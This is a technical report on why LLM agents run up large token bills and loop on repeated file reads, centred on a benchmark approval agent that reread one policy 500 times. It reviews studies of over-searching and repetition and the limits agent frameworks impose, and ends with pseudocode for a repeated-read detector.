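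An agent can stay well within the context window on every call and still use much of its token budget, because the budget counts the input to all the calls combined.

### How the total grows

Suppose the first call's input is *c* tokens, each call adds *d* tokens to the history, and the run takes *N* calls. The second call's input is then *c* + *d*, and the last call's is *c* + (*N* − 1)*d*. Adding up all the calls gives:

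total input = *N*·*c* + *d*·*N*(*N* − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the calls in a long run nearly quadruples the total. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) and *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describe this quadratic growth in agents that resend their full history.

In the designer's case, suppose the instructions and request take up 2,000 tokens and each file adds 1,500:

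| Calls | Input to the last call | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,500 | 17,000 |
| 40 | 60,500 | 1,250,000 |
| 174 | 261,500 | 22,924,500 |

Ten times as many calls use about 74 times as many tokens. Call 175 would no longer fit in a window of MiMo's size.

Token use in real runs can grow even faster. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer biomedical questions by searching a document collection. A session with three calls used 36,000 tokens, and one with five calls used about 250,000, roughly seven times as many. If every call added the same amount of text, the formula would give a ratio of at most 3.3, so the longer session must also have added more text per call.

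Much of this resent text is of no further use. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that, in benchmark runs, an agent later referred to 29% of the tokens from file reads. A second copy of an unchanged policy presumably adds nothing.

Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider keeps the results of processing the start of a prompt, and if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and charges less for that part. An agent that only adds to its history benefits on nearly every call. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) measured coding sessions totaling nearly a billion tokens, about 95% of them cached. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose uncached input cost five to six times as much as cached input. However, a cached token takes up as much of the context window as any other, and the number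 of cached tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls.

### The token counts in T-0007

The formula gives odd results for T-0007, the run in which MiMo's legal agent kept requesting policy files until the context window overflowed. Yu and colleagues report 104,307,660 input tokens, 24,414 output tokens and a context window of 262,144 tokens. They don't give the number of calls or the size of each, so the figures below are this report's estimates from those totals.

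No call could exceed 262,144 tokens, so the agent needed at least 398 calls to use 104 million, and that few only if every call filled the window. If the context instead grew steadily from almost nothing to the limit, the average call was half the limit and the agent made about 796 calls. Each call then added only about 330 tokens, or roughly 250 words, to the context.

That is very short for a policy file. The benchmark's policy corpus has 60 handbook pages and 11 GDPR articles, with about 840,000 characters in total, or 210,000 tokens at the usual estimate of four characters per token. That averages about 3,000 tokens per page or article, although the files in the agent's workspace may have been shorter. At 3,000 tokens per read, the agent would have filled the window in fewer than 90 reads and used about 11 million input tokens, a ninth of the reported total. It could have read the entire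 corpus once and still had room to write a decision.

Unless the total is wrong, the additions must have been small, or the history must have been shortened or restarted. Many of the reads may have failed. Yu and colleagues list the file requested 500 times as "escalation_ethics.md", with no folder, but they list the policy on reviewing material with its folder. If the agent left the folder out of its requests, the harness may have returned a short "file not found" message each time. The agent would then have been repeating a failed request, and "error", the label for read failures, would have been a correct answer. But Yu and colleagues describe these operations as rereading, and they may have shortened the file name in their paper.

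Summarising could also have kept the history short. If the harness's 50,000-token trigger for summarising had worked throughout, the agent would have needed at least 2,087 calls to use 104 million tokens, and the context window should never have overflowed. Perhaps the trigger worked for only part of the run. A model can also request many files in one reply, which could take the context from below 50,000 tokens to above the window's limit before the harness could summarise.

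The total may instead cover several attempts. The operations agent received a server error rather than a timeout, which suggests that its last request to the legal agent ended within the 400 seconds allowed. Fitting 398 calls with full windows into that time would take about one call per second, which is implausibly fast. If the operations agent sent the request several times, each attempt could have started with an empty history, filled the window with files of normal length and crashed. Nine attempts of about 87 calls each would produce roughly the right total. The operations agent itself used 335,544 input tokens, which seems like a lot for forwarding one request, though its tool descriptions may have been long.

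The count could also be too high. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* found that a single model response can produce several log records that all repeat the same token count. In the sessions it studied, adding up the records gave 2.1 billion tokens, when the true total was 0.99 billion. T-0007 shows no specific sign of this mistake.

A list of input tokens per call would probably be enough to tell whether the context grew slowly, shrank after each summary or restarted from near zero.

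The agent produced 24,414 output tokens over at least 398 calls, an average of at most about 61 per call, which is enough to request a file and write a sentence or two. Unless the count leaves out reasoning tokens, the agent wrote little or no reasoning between reads, which suggests that MiMo's thinking mode was off.

### What an ordinary approval costs

Yu and colleagues also report the average input per task. The table shows some of their figures in thousands of tokens.

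| Model | All single-step approvals | Passed single-step approvals | All multi-step approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1,855 | 262 | 3,363 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 201 | 206 | 468 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 165 | 148 | 340 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 112 | 104 | 324 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 50 | 181 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 24 | 25 | 56 |

MiMo's average token use for single-step approvals is more than 16 times Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 35 times GPT-5.4's, but it overstates what a typical MiMo run uses. If the average covers all 80 tasks, they used about 148 million tokens in total, and T-0007 alone would account for about 70% of that. The other 79 would average about 550,000 tokens each, still about five times Claude's average, so T-0007 was probably not MiMo's only run with high token use. MiMo's multi-step approvals, which don't include T-0007, also suggest this, since they averaged seven times as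 many tokens as the next-highest model's. A median would have been more informative because one enormous run barely affects it.

High token use alone doesn't mean an agent is stuck. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best pass rate on single-step approvals and used almost four times as many tokens as GPT-5.4. MiniMax-M2.7 used the fewest tokens of any model and passed fewer than half of the approvals. Comparing a run with the same model's successful runs is more useful. T-0007 used about 400 times as many tokens as MiMo's average passed approval, so even a generous token limit would have caught it.

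### Keeping second copies out of the history

A harness can avoid adding text that is already in the model's context. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a question-answering agent that reads documents in passages of about 1,000 tokens. The harness records which passages the agent has opened. If the agent requests one again, it receives only the notice "This chunk has been read before".

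A read tracker would be easy to add to an approval agent, but nobody has shown how much it helps. Du and colleagues tested their system without individual search and reading tools, but never without the tracker. They also meant its notice to encourage the agent to explore other parts of the collection. That makes sense when the answer may be anywhere, but an approval agent that already has the form, the rule and the report needs to decide, and more exploring could make things worse.

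Tracking documents by file name can also miss a copy stored under another name. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues instead used a content hash, a short code computed from the text, so identical texts produce the same code wherever they are stored. Their harness discarded any retrieved document whose hash it had already recorded.

For an agent with only a document search tool, removing duplicates cut average use from 237,000 to 192,000 tokens per question, or 19%. But the average number of tool calls rose from 4.2 to 5.3, and the agent's top-ranked answer was correct on 63% of questions, down from 69%. When the agent could also search a graph of biomedical relations, tokens fell by 24% and accuracy rose slightly, but tool calls again increased, from 6.7 to 8.4. The tests used one dataset and one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the changes in accuracy may not hold for other data or models. The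 rise in tool calls is more worrying for approval work, because the agent used some of the saved tokens for more retrieval without being told to.

Keeping duplicates out of the context can raise the final bill for an agent that never stops. In the designer's example, an agent that added 1,500 tokens per call would overflow the window after 174 calls and about 23 million tokens. If each repeated request and its notice added only 50 tokens after the first three files, the agent could continue for more than 5,000 calls and use nearly 700 million tokens before the window overflowed. Read tracking keeps the context short, which delays the overflow, and without a limit on calls or spending, nothing else would end the run.

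### When summarising leads to more rereading

Summarising, also called compaction, replaces older history with a shorter version. If it works, it limits the size of each call, so total token use grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than its square. *Agentic Context Management* gives an example with turns of 500 tokens. Over 200 turns, resending everything uses about 13 times as many tokens as capping the context at 4,000 tokens.

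The summary may leave out something the agent still needs. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, cite data from 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context. When compaction repeats, each summary builds on the one before, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a later summary can only discard more. An approval agent might keep "contractors need a background check" but lose the 90-day threshold. It would then have good reason to reopen the policy, and the extra text would make the next compaction happen sooner.

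Some evidence of this cycle comes from coding agents. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) examined nine transcripts and found 61 rereads within a session. In 24 of these (39%), the agent had first read the content before a compaction. But three runs accounted for 55 of the 61 rereads, and four had none despite at least one compaction each. Without matching runs that kept their full history, we can't tell how many of the 24 would have happened without compaction.

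Summarising can also lead a model to reread too little. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if a summary preserves most of the information, the model may assume it is complete and not go back to the file when it should. For approvals, this could be worse than rereading, because the agent might apply a rule without knowing about an exception that the summary left out.

Their own method deletes tool outputs longer than 500 characters instead of summarising them, and keeps a short record of each tool call so that the agent can repeat the call if it needs the text. This worked well for programming, but nearly every policy file is longer than 500 characters. An agent prone to rereading would repeatedly lose its policies and be given a list of the calls that would retrieve them.

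Extra retrieval can cancel out the savings from shortening the context. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested ways of shortening tool outputs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The most aggressive setup cut the tool-output tokens delivered to the model by 38.4% but raised the bill by 6.8%. Cached text accounted for most of the input cost, which limited the possible savings, and compression sometimes led to more retrieval and more turns. Compaction also changes the start of the prompt, so the provider must reprocess the shortened history at full price.

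What is removed from the context seems to matter more than how much is removed. Satish and colleagues tested several ways of shortening the context on software repairs with Qwen3.5-35B, a model that also took the approval test. Replacing old tool outputs with a placeholder cut token use to 57% of the original, with little change in the success rate. Summarising the history cut token use to 59%, but the success rate fell by 11 percentage points.

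None of these studies tested approval agents, so they cannot show whether summarising contributed to the loop in T-0007. Summarising could explain why an agent would return to a policy a few times, but it is a less convincing explanation for 500 requests for an ethics escalation policy in a case about publicity waivers.

A summary for an approval agent should be fairly easy to design, because the agent needs few facts. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that the best compactions select the facts needed for the remaining work rather than narrate what has happened so far. In the designer's case, those facts are her status, the 60 days, the exact wording of the rule and the presence of the report. The harness could also put the original rule and form back into the context after every summary, which would take only a few thousand tokens. If the harness also tracks what the agent has read,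 it must clear that record whenever it removes the text from the context. Otherwise the agent could ask for a rule it can no longer see and be told only that it has already read it.

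## Why does an agent keep searching when it could decide?

In the best experiment on this question, published in October 2026, agents recognised that their searches were getting nowhere but searched again. This suggests that agents don't always act on their own judgment. The result may not apply to approval agents, because the agents tested were answering general-knowledge questions with a broken search tool, whereas an approval agent may already have the policy it needs.

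At least six things could explain why an agent keeps searching. The table applies them to the designer's request, where the agent has opened the form, the rule and the report and then asks for the rule again.

| Possible cause | In the designer's case |
|---|---|
| The agent misjudges what it has read | It does not recognise that the background-check rule settles the request |
| It expects more searching to pay off | It estimates that another file could contain an exception |
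| It does not know its limits | Nobody has told it how many files it may open, or that giving no answer counts as a failure |
| It has fallen into textual repetition | Its earlier requests for the policy file make another one the likeliest next output |
| Its training encouraged searching | Its developers rewarded correct answers and charged nothing for extra searches |
| It judges correctly but does not act on the judgement | It notes that the file adds nothing new, then opens it again |

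Several of these causes could affect the same run, but they need different fixes. For example, telling an agent how many calls it has left helps only if it lacked that information, and improving its reading skills won't help if it already reads well.

### Searching for something that isn't there

Some long searches are fairly reasonable, because the agent has not found what it needs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents through 830 difficult questions. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, where human annotators had marked those relevant to each question. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches found no new relevant document.

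Failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones. In 48% to 64% of failed runs, the agent never found a document containing the answer. Liu and colleagues call this "rational continuation under failed retrieval", since an agent without an answer has a reason to keep looking. Continuing may be less rational than the term suggests, because they also found that agents rarely found late in a run what they had missed early.

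One of the six agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mostly because its context window overflowed. Many of these runs resemble commitment failures, because Liu and colleagues' percentages imply that in about 120 of the 315 unanswered runs, the agent had already found at least one document containing the answer. The questions were harder than average, though, and the other five agents got 10.5% to 59% of them right.

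Other questions have no answer to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, wrote a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With a search tool, the nine models tested answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without one, but declined to answer only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the cost kept rising. Setting the same model to reason harder nearly tripled the cost per correct response and left overall accuracy at about 60%.

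Xie and colleagues suggest that models treat an unanswerable question as one they could answer by searching harder. Documents mostly record what people know and seldom state that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When every document a model retrieved indicated this, the model declined to answer at least about 90% of the time.

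Policy folders probably have the same gap. A handbook lists the rules that exist but rarely includes a statement that no rule covers a particular request. An agent that requires written proof before it answers "out of scope" could read every file and still not find it.

Xie and colleagues also mention training as a possible cause. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer, which encourages longer reasoning and does little to discourage unnecessary work. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training one model with a penalty for searches and another without. They tried three changes to the instructions, such as telling the model it could decline to answer. These raised correct refusals by 11.5 percentage points on average and slightly lowered accuracy on answerable questions. They concluded that the models still could not search rationally.

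### Repetition loops

A model can also get stuck repeating itself for reasons that have little to do with evidence. It writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely. Yu and colleagues ran EntCollabBench at temperature 0, so repetition is an obvious possible cause in the MiMo case.

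Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-word or 30-token phrase at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. The models also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

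One of their explanations is mathematical. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the writer makes progress with probability 1 − *p* and takes an easy, repetitive step, such as restating a known fact, with probability *p*. If the model cannot tell which of *n* possible next steps is the right one, it divides the probability of making progress among them:

probability of each progress step = (1 − *p*)/*n*

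With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each progress step gets 0.14, while the repetitive step keeps its 0.3. The repetitive step is therefore the most likely option, even though the training examples made progress 70% of the time. At temperature 0 the model takes it every time. A model also becomes more likely to repeat text the more often it has already repeated it.

An approval agent could get stuck in this way if it is unsure which of the six labels is right. Opening the policy again might then be more likely than any one label, though less likely than all six combined. The analogy is weaker if every decision starts with the same words, because the model can write those words before choosing a label, so their probability is the sum of the probabilities of all six labels.

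Repetition does fit some features of T-0007, in which the agent requested one file 500 times and wrote very little between requests. Ordinary over-searching involves less repetition. In the study by Liu and colleagues, five of the six agents sent nearly the same query twice in a row at most 1.5% of the time, and the sixth did so 5% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that repetition is not the whole cause. MiMo has 309 billion parameters, and larger models tend to loop less. In the same test, most of the other models decided most of their single-step requests correctly. Pipis and colleagues also studied repetition within a single response, whereas an approval agent receives new text from the harness between tool calls. They found that raising the temperature, which is easy to try, reduces loops but doesn't fix the underlying errors, so responses remain longer than necessary.

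### Seven agents and a broken search tool

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separately measures how an agent judges its search results, what it expects from searching further, and what it does next.

The questions came from HotpotQA, and each required facts from two different passages. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent could search the collection, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish with an answer. It could take at most eight actions, though the basic prompt did not mention this limit.

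The researchers then made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In one condition every result was bad. In others the tool recovered after one, two or three bad results, failed from the third result onwards, or worked throughout. An agent would therefore do poorly if it always gave up at the first bad result or never gave up at all.

To find out how the agent rated each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy to answer in one word whether the last result had been useful. The original agent never saw this exchange, so the question could not influence its next step.

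Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents. Four ran on open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), one on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one on Claude Sonnet 5. The seventh was Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had trained to search.

Every agent whose judgements were recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most agents also recognised useful results, calling one of the two necessary paragraphs useful 77% to 98% of the time when it first appeared. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B, at 57%, and Search-R1, which called most genuine results useless too.

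However, the agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer for at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B did so for 1 of 292 questions, Qwen3-32B for 19 of 284, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 1 of 284. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of the 284 right when the harness forced it to answer at that point. On the sixth step of one run, it recalled a fact it needed, then kept searching until it ran out of actions.

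This is strong evidence against misjudgement as the main cause, at least in short runs. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) instead attributes the problem to "inertia bias", in which agents lose objectivity about their own past actions. Isolating parts of the context from each other produced an agent that outperformed its baseline while using 33% fewer tokens. Both accounts could be right, because Zhang and colleagues stopped their agents after eight actions, while the deep-research agents in the other paper can build up much longer histories, which may distort their judgement more. T-0007 was also a very long run.

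Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents expected more searching to pay off, by asking three of the smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, which could partly explain its behaviour. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. These estimates are self-reports, so they may not reflect what drives the models' choices.

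After five useless results, these three models would have done better to answer than to keep searching. Their answers at that point were correct 15% to 17% of the time, while searching further led to a correct answer at most 7% of the time.

### Stopping on the evidence or by the clock

An agent that stops searching may be responding to bad results, or only to the number of steps it has taken. If a tool is broken from the start, bad results accumulate with every step, so an agent that always stops at step six will appear to stop because of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step, using a measure they call the time-matched contrast.

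For example, suppose an agent has just read its fourth result. In some runs, it has judged all four useless. In others, it judged the second useful and the third and fourth useless. If it now answers in 40% of runs in the first group and 10% in the second, the contrast is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30, which means that an unbroken series of useless results makes it more likely to stop. The contrast would be zero if stopping depended only on how long the agent had searched, and negative if the agent answered more often after seeing something useful.

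Without any help, all four open models had slightly negative contrasts, from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative contrast can occur without any fault in the agent, since an agent with some useful evidence has more reason to answer. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of useful evidence from that of useless results. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points. That chance should have risen clearly if the agents had been acting on their judgements.

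### What each change to the prompt did

The agents may have kept searching because they lacked information. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added the information most likely to be missing to the prompt and measured the contrast each time. The last row shows a rule that the harness enforced.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
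| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Stated price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Enforced stopping rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The agents might have kept searching because they treated evidence as a requirement for answering. Allowing them to answer from memory barely changed the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often far too early. On questions where the tool recovered after three bad results, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any genuine result 55% of the time.

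**Budget.** The next prompt added that the agent had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and it showed the number of actions left. The three smaller models then answered more often, but when the tool was broken throughout, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget to 16 moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many tool calls and were no more successful. An approval agent with a stated limit of 20 calls might likewise wait until the twentieth to decide, regardless of what it had found earlier.

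Success rates alone would not have shown this. The stated budget raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success across the six conditions from 19.2% to 32.8%, compared with 23.7% under the enforced rule. Answering at the deadline is a good strategy if searches carry no penalty and the deadline is close, but it becomes wasteful when the only limit is the context window.

The researchers also told the agents to stop and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed this rule, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B tended to answer early regardless of how they had judged the results. On the 200 questions used for this comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was five percentage points lower than when the harness enforced the same rule.

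Another prompt promised one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each search. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence, and its success rate was 66.3%, about five percentage points higher than under the enforced rule. Some of that lead may not be real, because changes to how the harness read the model's replies favoured the newer runs. Still, if the aim was to get more correct answers from this model, the penalty worked at least as well as the rule.

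The agents might also have kept searching because they lost track of how many results had been useless, even if they judged each one correctly. To test this, the researchers wrote the count into the conversation at every step and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. None of the three models they tested this way stopped in response to the count.

Stopping can also look like giving up, so another test offered a second search tool that worked. When the main tool was broken throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B typically switched after one useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate fell from 50% with a working main tool to 5%. For an approval agent, the nearest equivalent of switching tools is probably escalation, and some agents may not escalate promptly even when the prompt describes that option.

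### When the harness enforces the rule

Under the enforced rule, the harness counted how many results in a row the agent had judged useless. After five, it removed the search tools and prompted the agent to answer. The large positive contrasts in the last row of the table are expected, because the harness, not the agent, ended the search.

Average success across the six conditions rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku gained the most. With a tool that was broken throughout, it went from no correct answers to 38% correct. Doubling the budget did not change the typical stopping point.

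For some models, much of the gain came from stopping at all rather than from stopping at the right moment. As a control, Zhang and colleagues sent the harness "useless" signals as often as before, but at random steps. The random signals produced about three quarters of the improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, over half for Llama-3.1-8B and about a fifth for Qwen3-8B. A simple program that compared the words in each result with those in the question worked about as well as the agents' own judgements.

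The rule can also stop an agent just before the evidence arrives. In another test, the tool recovered after five bad results, just as the rule took effect, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% without the rule to 19.7% with it. The researchers chose the threshold of five for tools that recover within three results, so another tool would need its own threshold.

The main pattern held when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 300 new questions. They wrote down their predictions first, and all nineteen tests came out as predicted. On 292 claims that the agent had to confirm or refute, the rule raised success by 12.9 to 20.1 points, partly because a random guess is right half the time. The researchers also tried bad results that were on-topic and so harder to recognise. The open models still called these results useless 84% to 97% of the time, and after five in a row they answered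 2% to 23% of questions.

### Do stronger models stop on the evidence?

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any prompting. Its judgements were mostly missing from the saved data, so the researchers compared runs by when the tool had actually failed. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had been broken from the start than if it had failed only from the third result.

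Sonnet still over-searched. With a broken tool, the enforced rule took effect on 65 of Sonnet's 100 questions. Without the rule, Sonnet had used up its budget on 29 of those 65. The rule raised Sonnet's success with the broken tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across all six conditions was 2.2 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.051). With 100 questions, the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

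Letting a model reason for longer changed when it stopped but not why. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when its tool was broken, up from 11% without reasoning. But when the tool recovered after two bad results, the model answered before seeing a genuine result 47% of the time.

The results for Search-R1 do not support the theory that training encourages over-searching. Its developers trained it on questions from HotpotQA and other sources, rewarding correct final answers. With a broken tool, it answered 53% of questions, while Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was built from, answered 52%. The comparison is rough because the two used different prompts, but it gives no sign that the training made Search-R1 search longer. The training evidently did not teach it to stop based on the evidence either.

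### Does the finding carry over to approvals?

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that kept searching after useless results, but the designer's agent already has a useful rule and a report that satisfies it. When the search tool worked throughout, six of the seven agents in the study answered 42% to 71% of questions correctly, so they often stopped once they had the facts. Continuing to search after five useless results in a row is therefore weak evidence that an agent would also keep searching after a useful one.

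*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tests a method that ends a search once the evidence covers every step of a question. Without it, a small agent with 3 billion parameters searched until its budget ran out on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset, although the necessary facts were in the collection it was searching. When Roh and Han stopped the agent as soon as it had found the facts on the dataset's own list, it needed 20% to 45% fewer rounds of searching and its accuracy changed by less than two points, so much of its searching came after it had what it needed.

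A 7-billion-parameter agent had almost the opposite problem. On 51% to 79% of questions, it stopped before its evidence covered every step, and it used up its budget on no more than 0.5%. A stopping rule tuned on the smaller agent would therefore address the wrong mistake if applied to the larger one.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) also found a gap between judging and acting, in work closer to company policy. It tested mostly fast models that choose from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. The researchers presented 19,663 situations, some involving customer-service policies, and asked each model factual questions about the situation and, separately, what to do next. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. When the researchers edited the policy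 in another part of the study, the models read the edits correctly but acted on them in only 22% to 72% of cases.

This supports the idea that an agent can understand a rule and fail to apply it. It is weaker evidence about endless searching, because these models had to choose an action every time. Li and colleagues warn that their questions may not have covered every fact a decision required, so some of these errors may come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

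Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for the gap in the model's internal activity. They could often read two signals there: whether the model treated a tool as necessary and whether it would call the tool. Just before the model acted, the two signals pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This might explain how a model can represent a search as pointless and still make it. But they studied whether a model calls a tool at all, and nobody seems to have looked for the same pattern in an agent that has already made many calls.

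The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study sometimes retrieved a paragraph they had already seen. Even when it was one of the two that contained the necessary facts, they classed the repeat as useful only 3% to 17% of the time. If asked, an approval agent would probably also classify a second copy of the background-check rule as adding nothing, but it might still keep searching.

The enforced rule would need to change for approvals because it makes the agent answer from memory. That is harmless in a quiz, but an approval agent must follow the organisation's written policy, and a guess could let an unscreened contractor into the building. After several useless reads, the harness should instead prompt the agent to decide from the files already open or return a label such as "documents missing" or "error".

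### The cause of the MiMo loop is still unknown

No published study appears to have isolated the cause of the loop in EntCollabBench. Yu and colleagues did not ask the agent to assess the files, vary the temperature, or tell the agent how many calls it had left.

A tendency to repeat itself seems the best explanation for MiMo's 500 requests for the same file, especially at temperature 0. It is also plausible that MiMo failed to act on its own judgements, but there is no record of them to compare with its actions. MiMo may even have wrongly judged the ethics policy relevant to publicity waivers, in which case it was misreading from the start.

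The answer also depends on what the harness returned when the agent requested the ethics policy. The low token count per call might mean that the requests were failing. If so, the agent was in nearly the same position as the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, whose tool kept returning nothing useful. But if the harness returned the full policy each time, the agent had text it could read and still didn't decide, so the experiment is a much weaker guide to why it kept searching.

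## Which rules stop an agent by counting or comparing its searches?

A harness can stop a loop without understanding the policy or knowing what caused the loop. It can count the agent's calls, add up their cost, or check whether the latest search returned anything new. Most of these rules would probably have ended the MiMo run on T-0007 long before it reached 100 million tokens. But by default, most of the limits built into agent frameworks only end the run and leave the request undecided.

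Nobody seems to have tested these rules on approval agents. The evidence comes from question answering and from one vendor's trials on other tasks.

### Limits on calls, tokens, time and money

In the designer's case, the agent needs four model calls, so a limit of 12 would leave plenty of room for rereading. With the same file sizes as before, that limit would also cap the run at 123,000 input tokens, compared with nearly 23 million for a run that fills the context window.

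The number of calls is only a rough guide to resource use, because one call can request a single short form or twenty long policies. A token limit measures the text directly. A money limit also reflects caching and the prices of different models, and a time limit covers delays that use no tokens, such as a stalled file server. A harness can apply several of these limits and stop the agent when it reaches the first one.

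The limit has to cover the whole request. Microsoft describes a bug in TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs, in which two agents working on the same task kept separate counts, so a $2 cap on the run allowed each agent to spend $2. The fix was a shared record of spending. If the operations agent in T-0007 did resend its request, a limit that restarted with each attempt would have given the legal agent a full allowance every time.

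In 27 trials on web browsing and multi-agent software tasks, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. These results provide little evidence about the quality of the answers, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap doesn't check whether an answer is right.

### What agent frameworks return at the limit

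Developers often build agents on a framework that supplies a ready-made harness. Anthropic's Agent SDK can limit turns or dollars, but only if the developer asks for it. LangChain, which publishes the LangChain and LangGraph frameworks, also leaves its limits on model and tool calls off by default. The JavaScript version of LangGraph has a default limit of 25 steps, according to LangChain's documentation. A February 2026 version of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a turn limit for the company's Agents SDK.

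| Limit | Default result | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Agent SDK, turns or dollars | An error result with no final text | The developer can resume the session |
| LangChain, model calls | The run ends | An error |
| LangChain, tool calls | The harness blocks the call, tells the model and continues | An error, or an end to the run with an explanation |
| LangGraph (JavaScript), steps | An error | The program can check the steps left and return its work so far |
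| OpenAI Agents SDK, turns | An error | A fallback output that the developer wrote in advance |

None of these results is an approval decision. OpenAI's fallback could contain one of the allowed labels, but every request that hit the limit would get the same one, so only something like escalation would be safe.

Whether a turn limit leaves room for the final reply can also matter. Anthropic advises developers to count each turn with tool calls and add one for the final reply. If the designer's agent opens one file per turn and the limit is three turns, the harness will stop it after it has read everything but before it can answer.

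LangGraph's steps are harder to relate to an agent's work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, nirgi reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. A reply explained that all the tool calls in one round count as a single step. If so, the default limit of 25 steps allows a simple agent about 12 model calls but doesn't limit how many files it opens in each round.

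LangChain's limit on calls to a single tool may be the most useful option for approvals. A developer could allow ten file reads, after which the harness would refuse further reads but still let the agent submit a decision. However, an agent like MiMo might keep requesting files anyway, so the developer would also need to limit model calls.

### Detecting repeated reads

A call limit must be high enough for the hardest legitimate request, so it lets a loop on an easy one run for a while. A repeat detector can act sooner. None of these frameworks appears to include one, but it takes only a few lines:

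```
count = empty table            # a new table for each request

after each retrieval:
    key = (tool, file, hash of the returned text)
    count[key] = count[key] + 1        # missing entries start at 0

    if count[key] == 3:
        warn the agent that this text has not changed
    if count[key] == 4:
        remove the retrieval tools
        ask for a final decision
```

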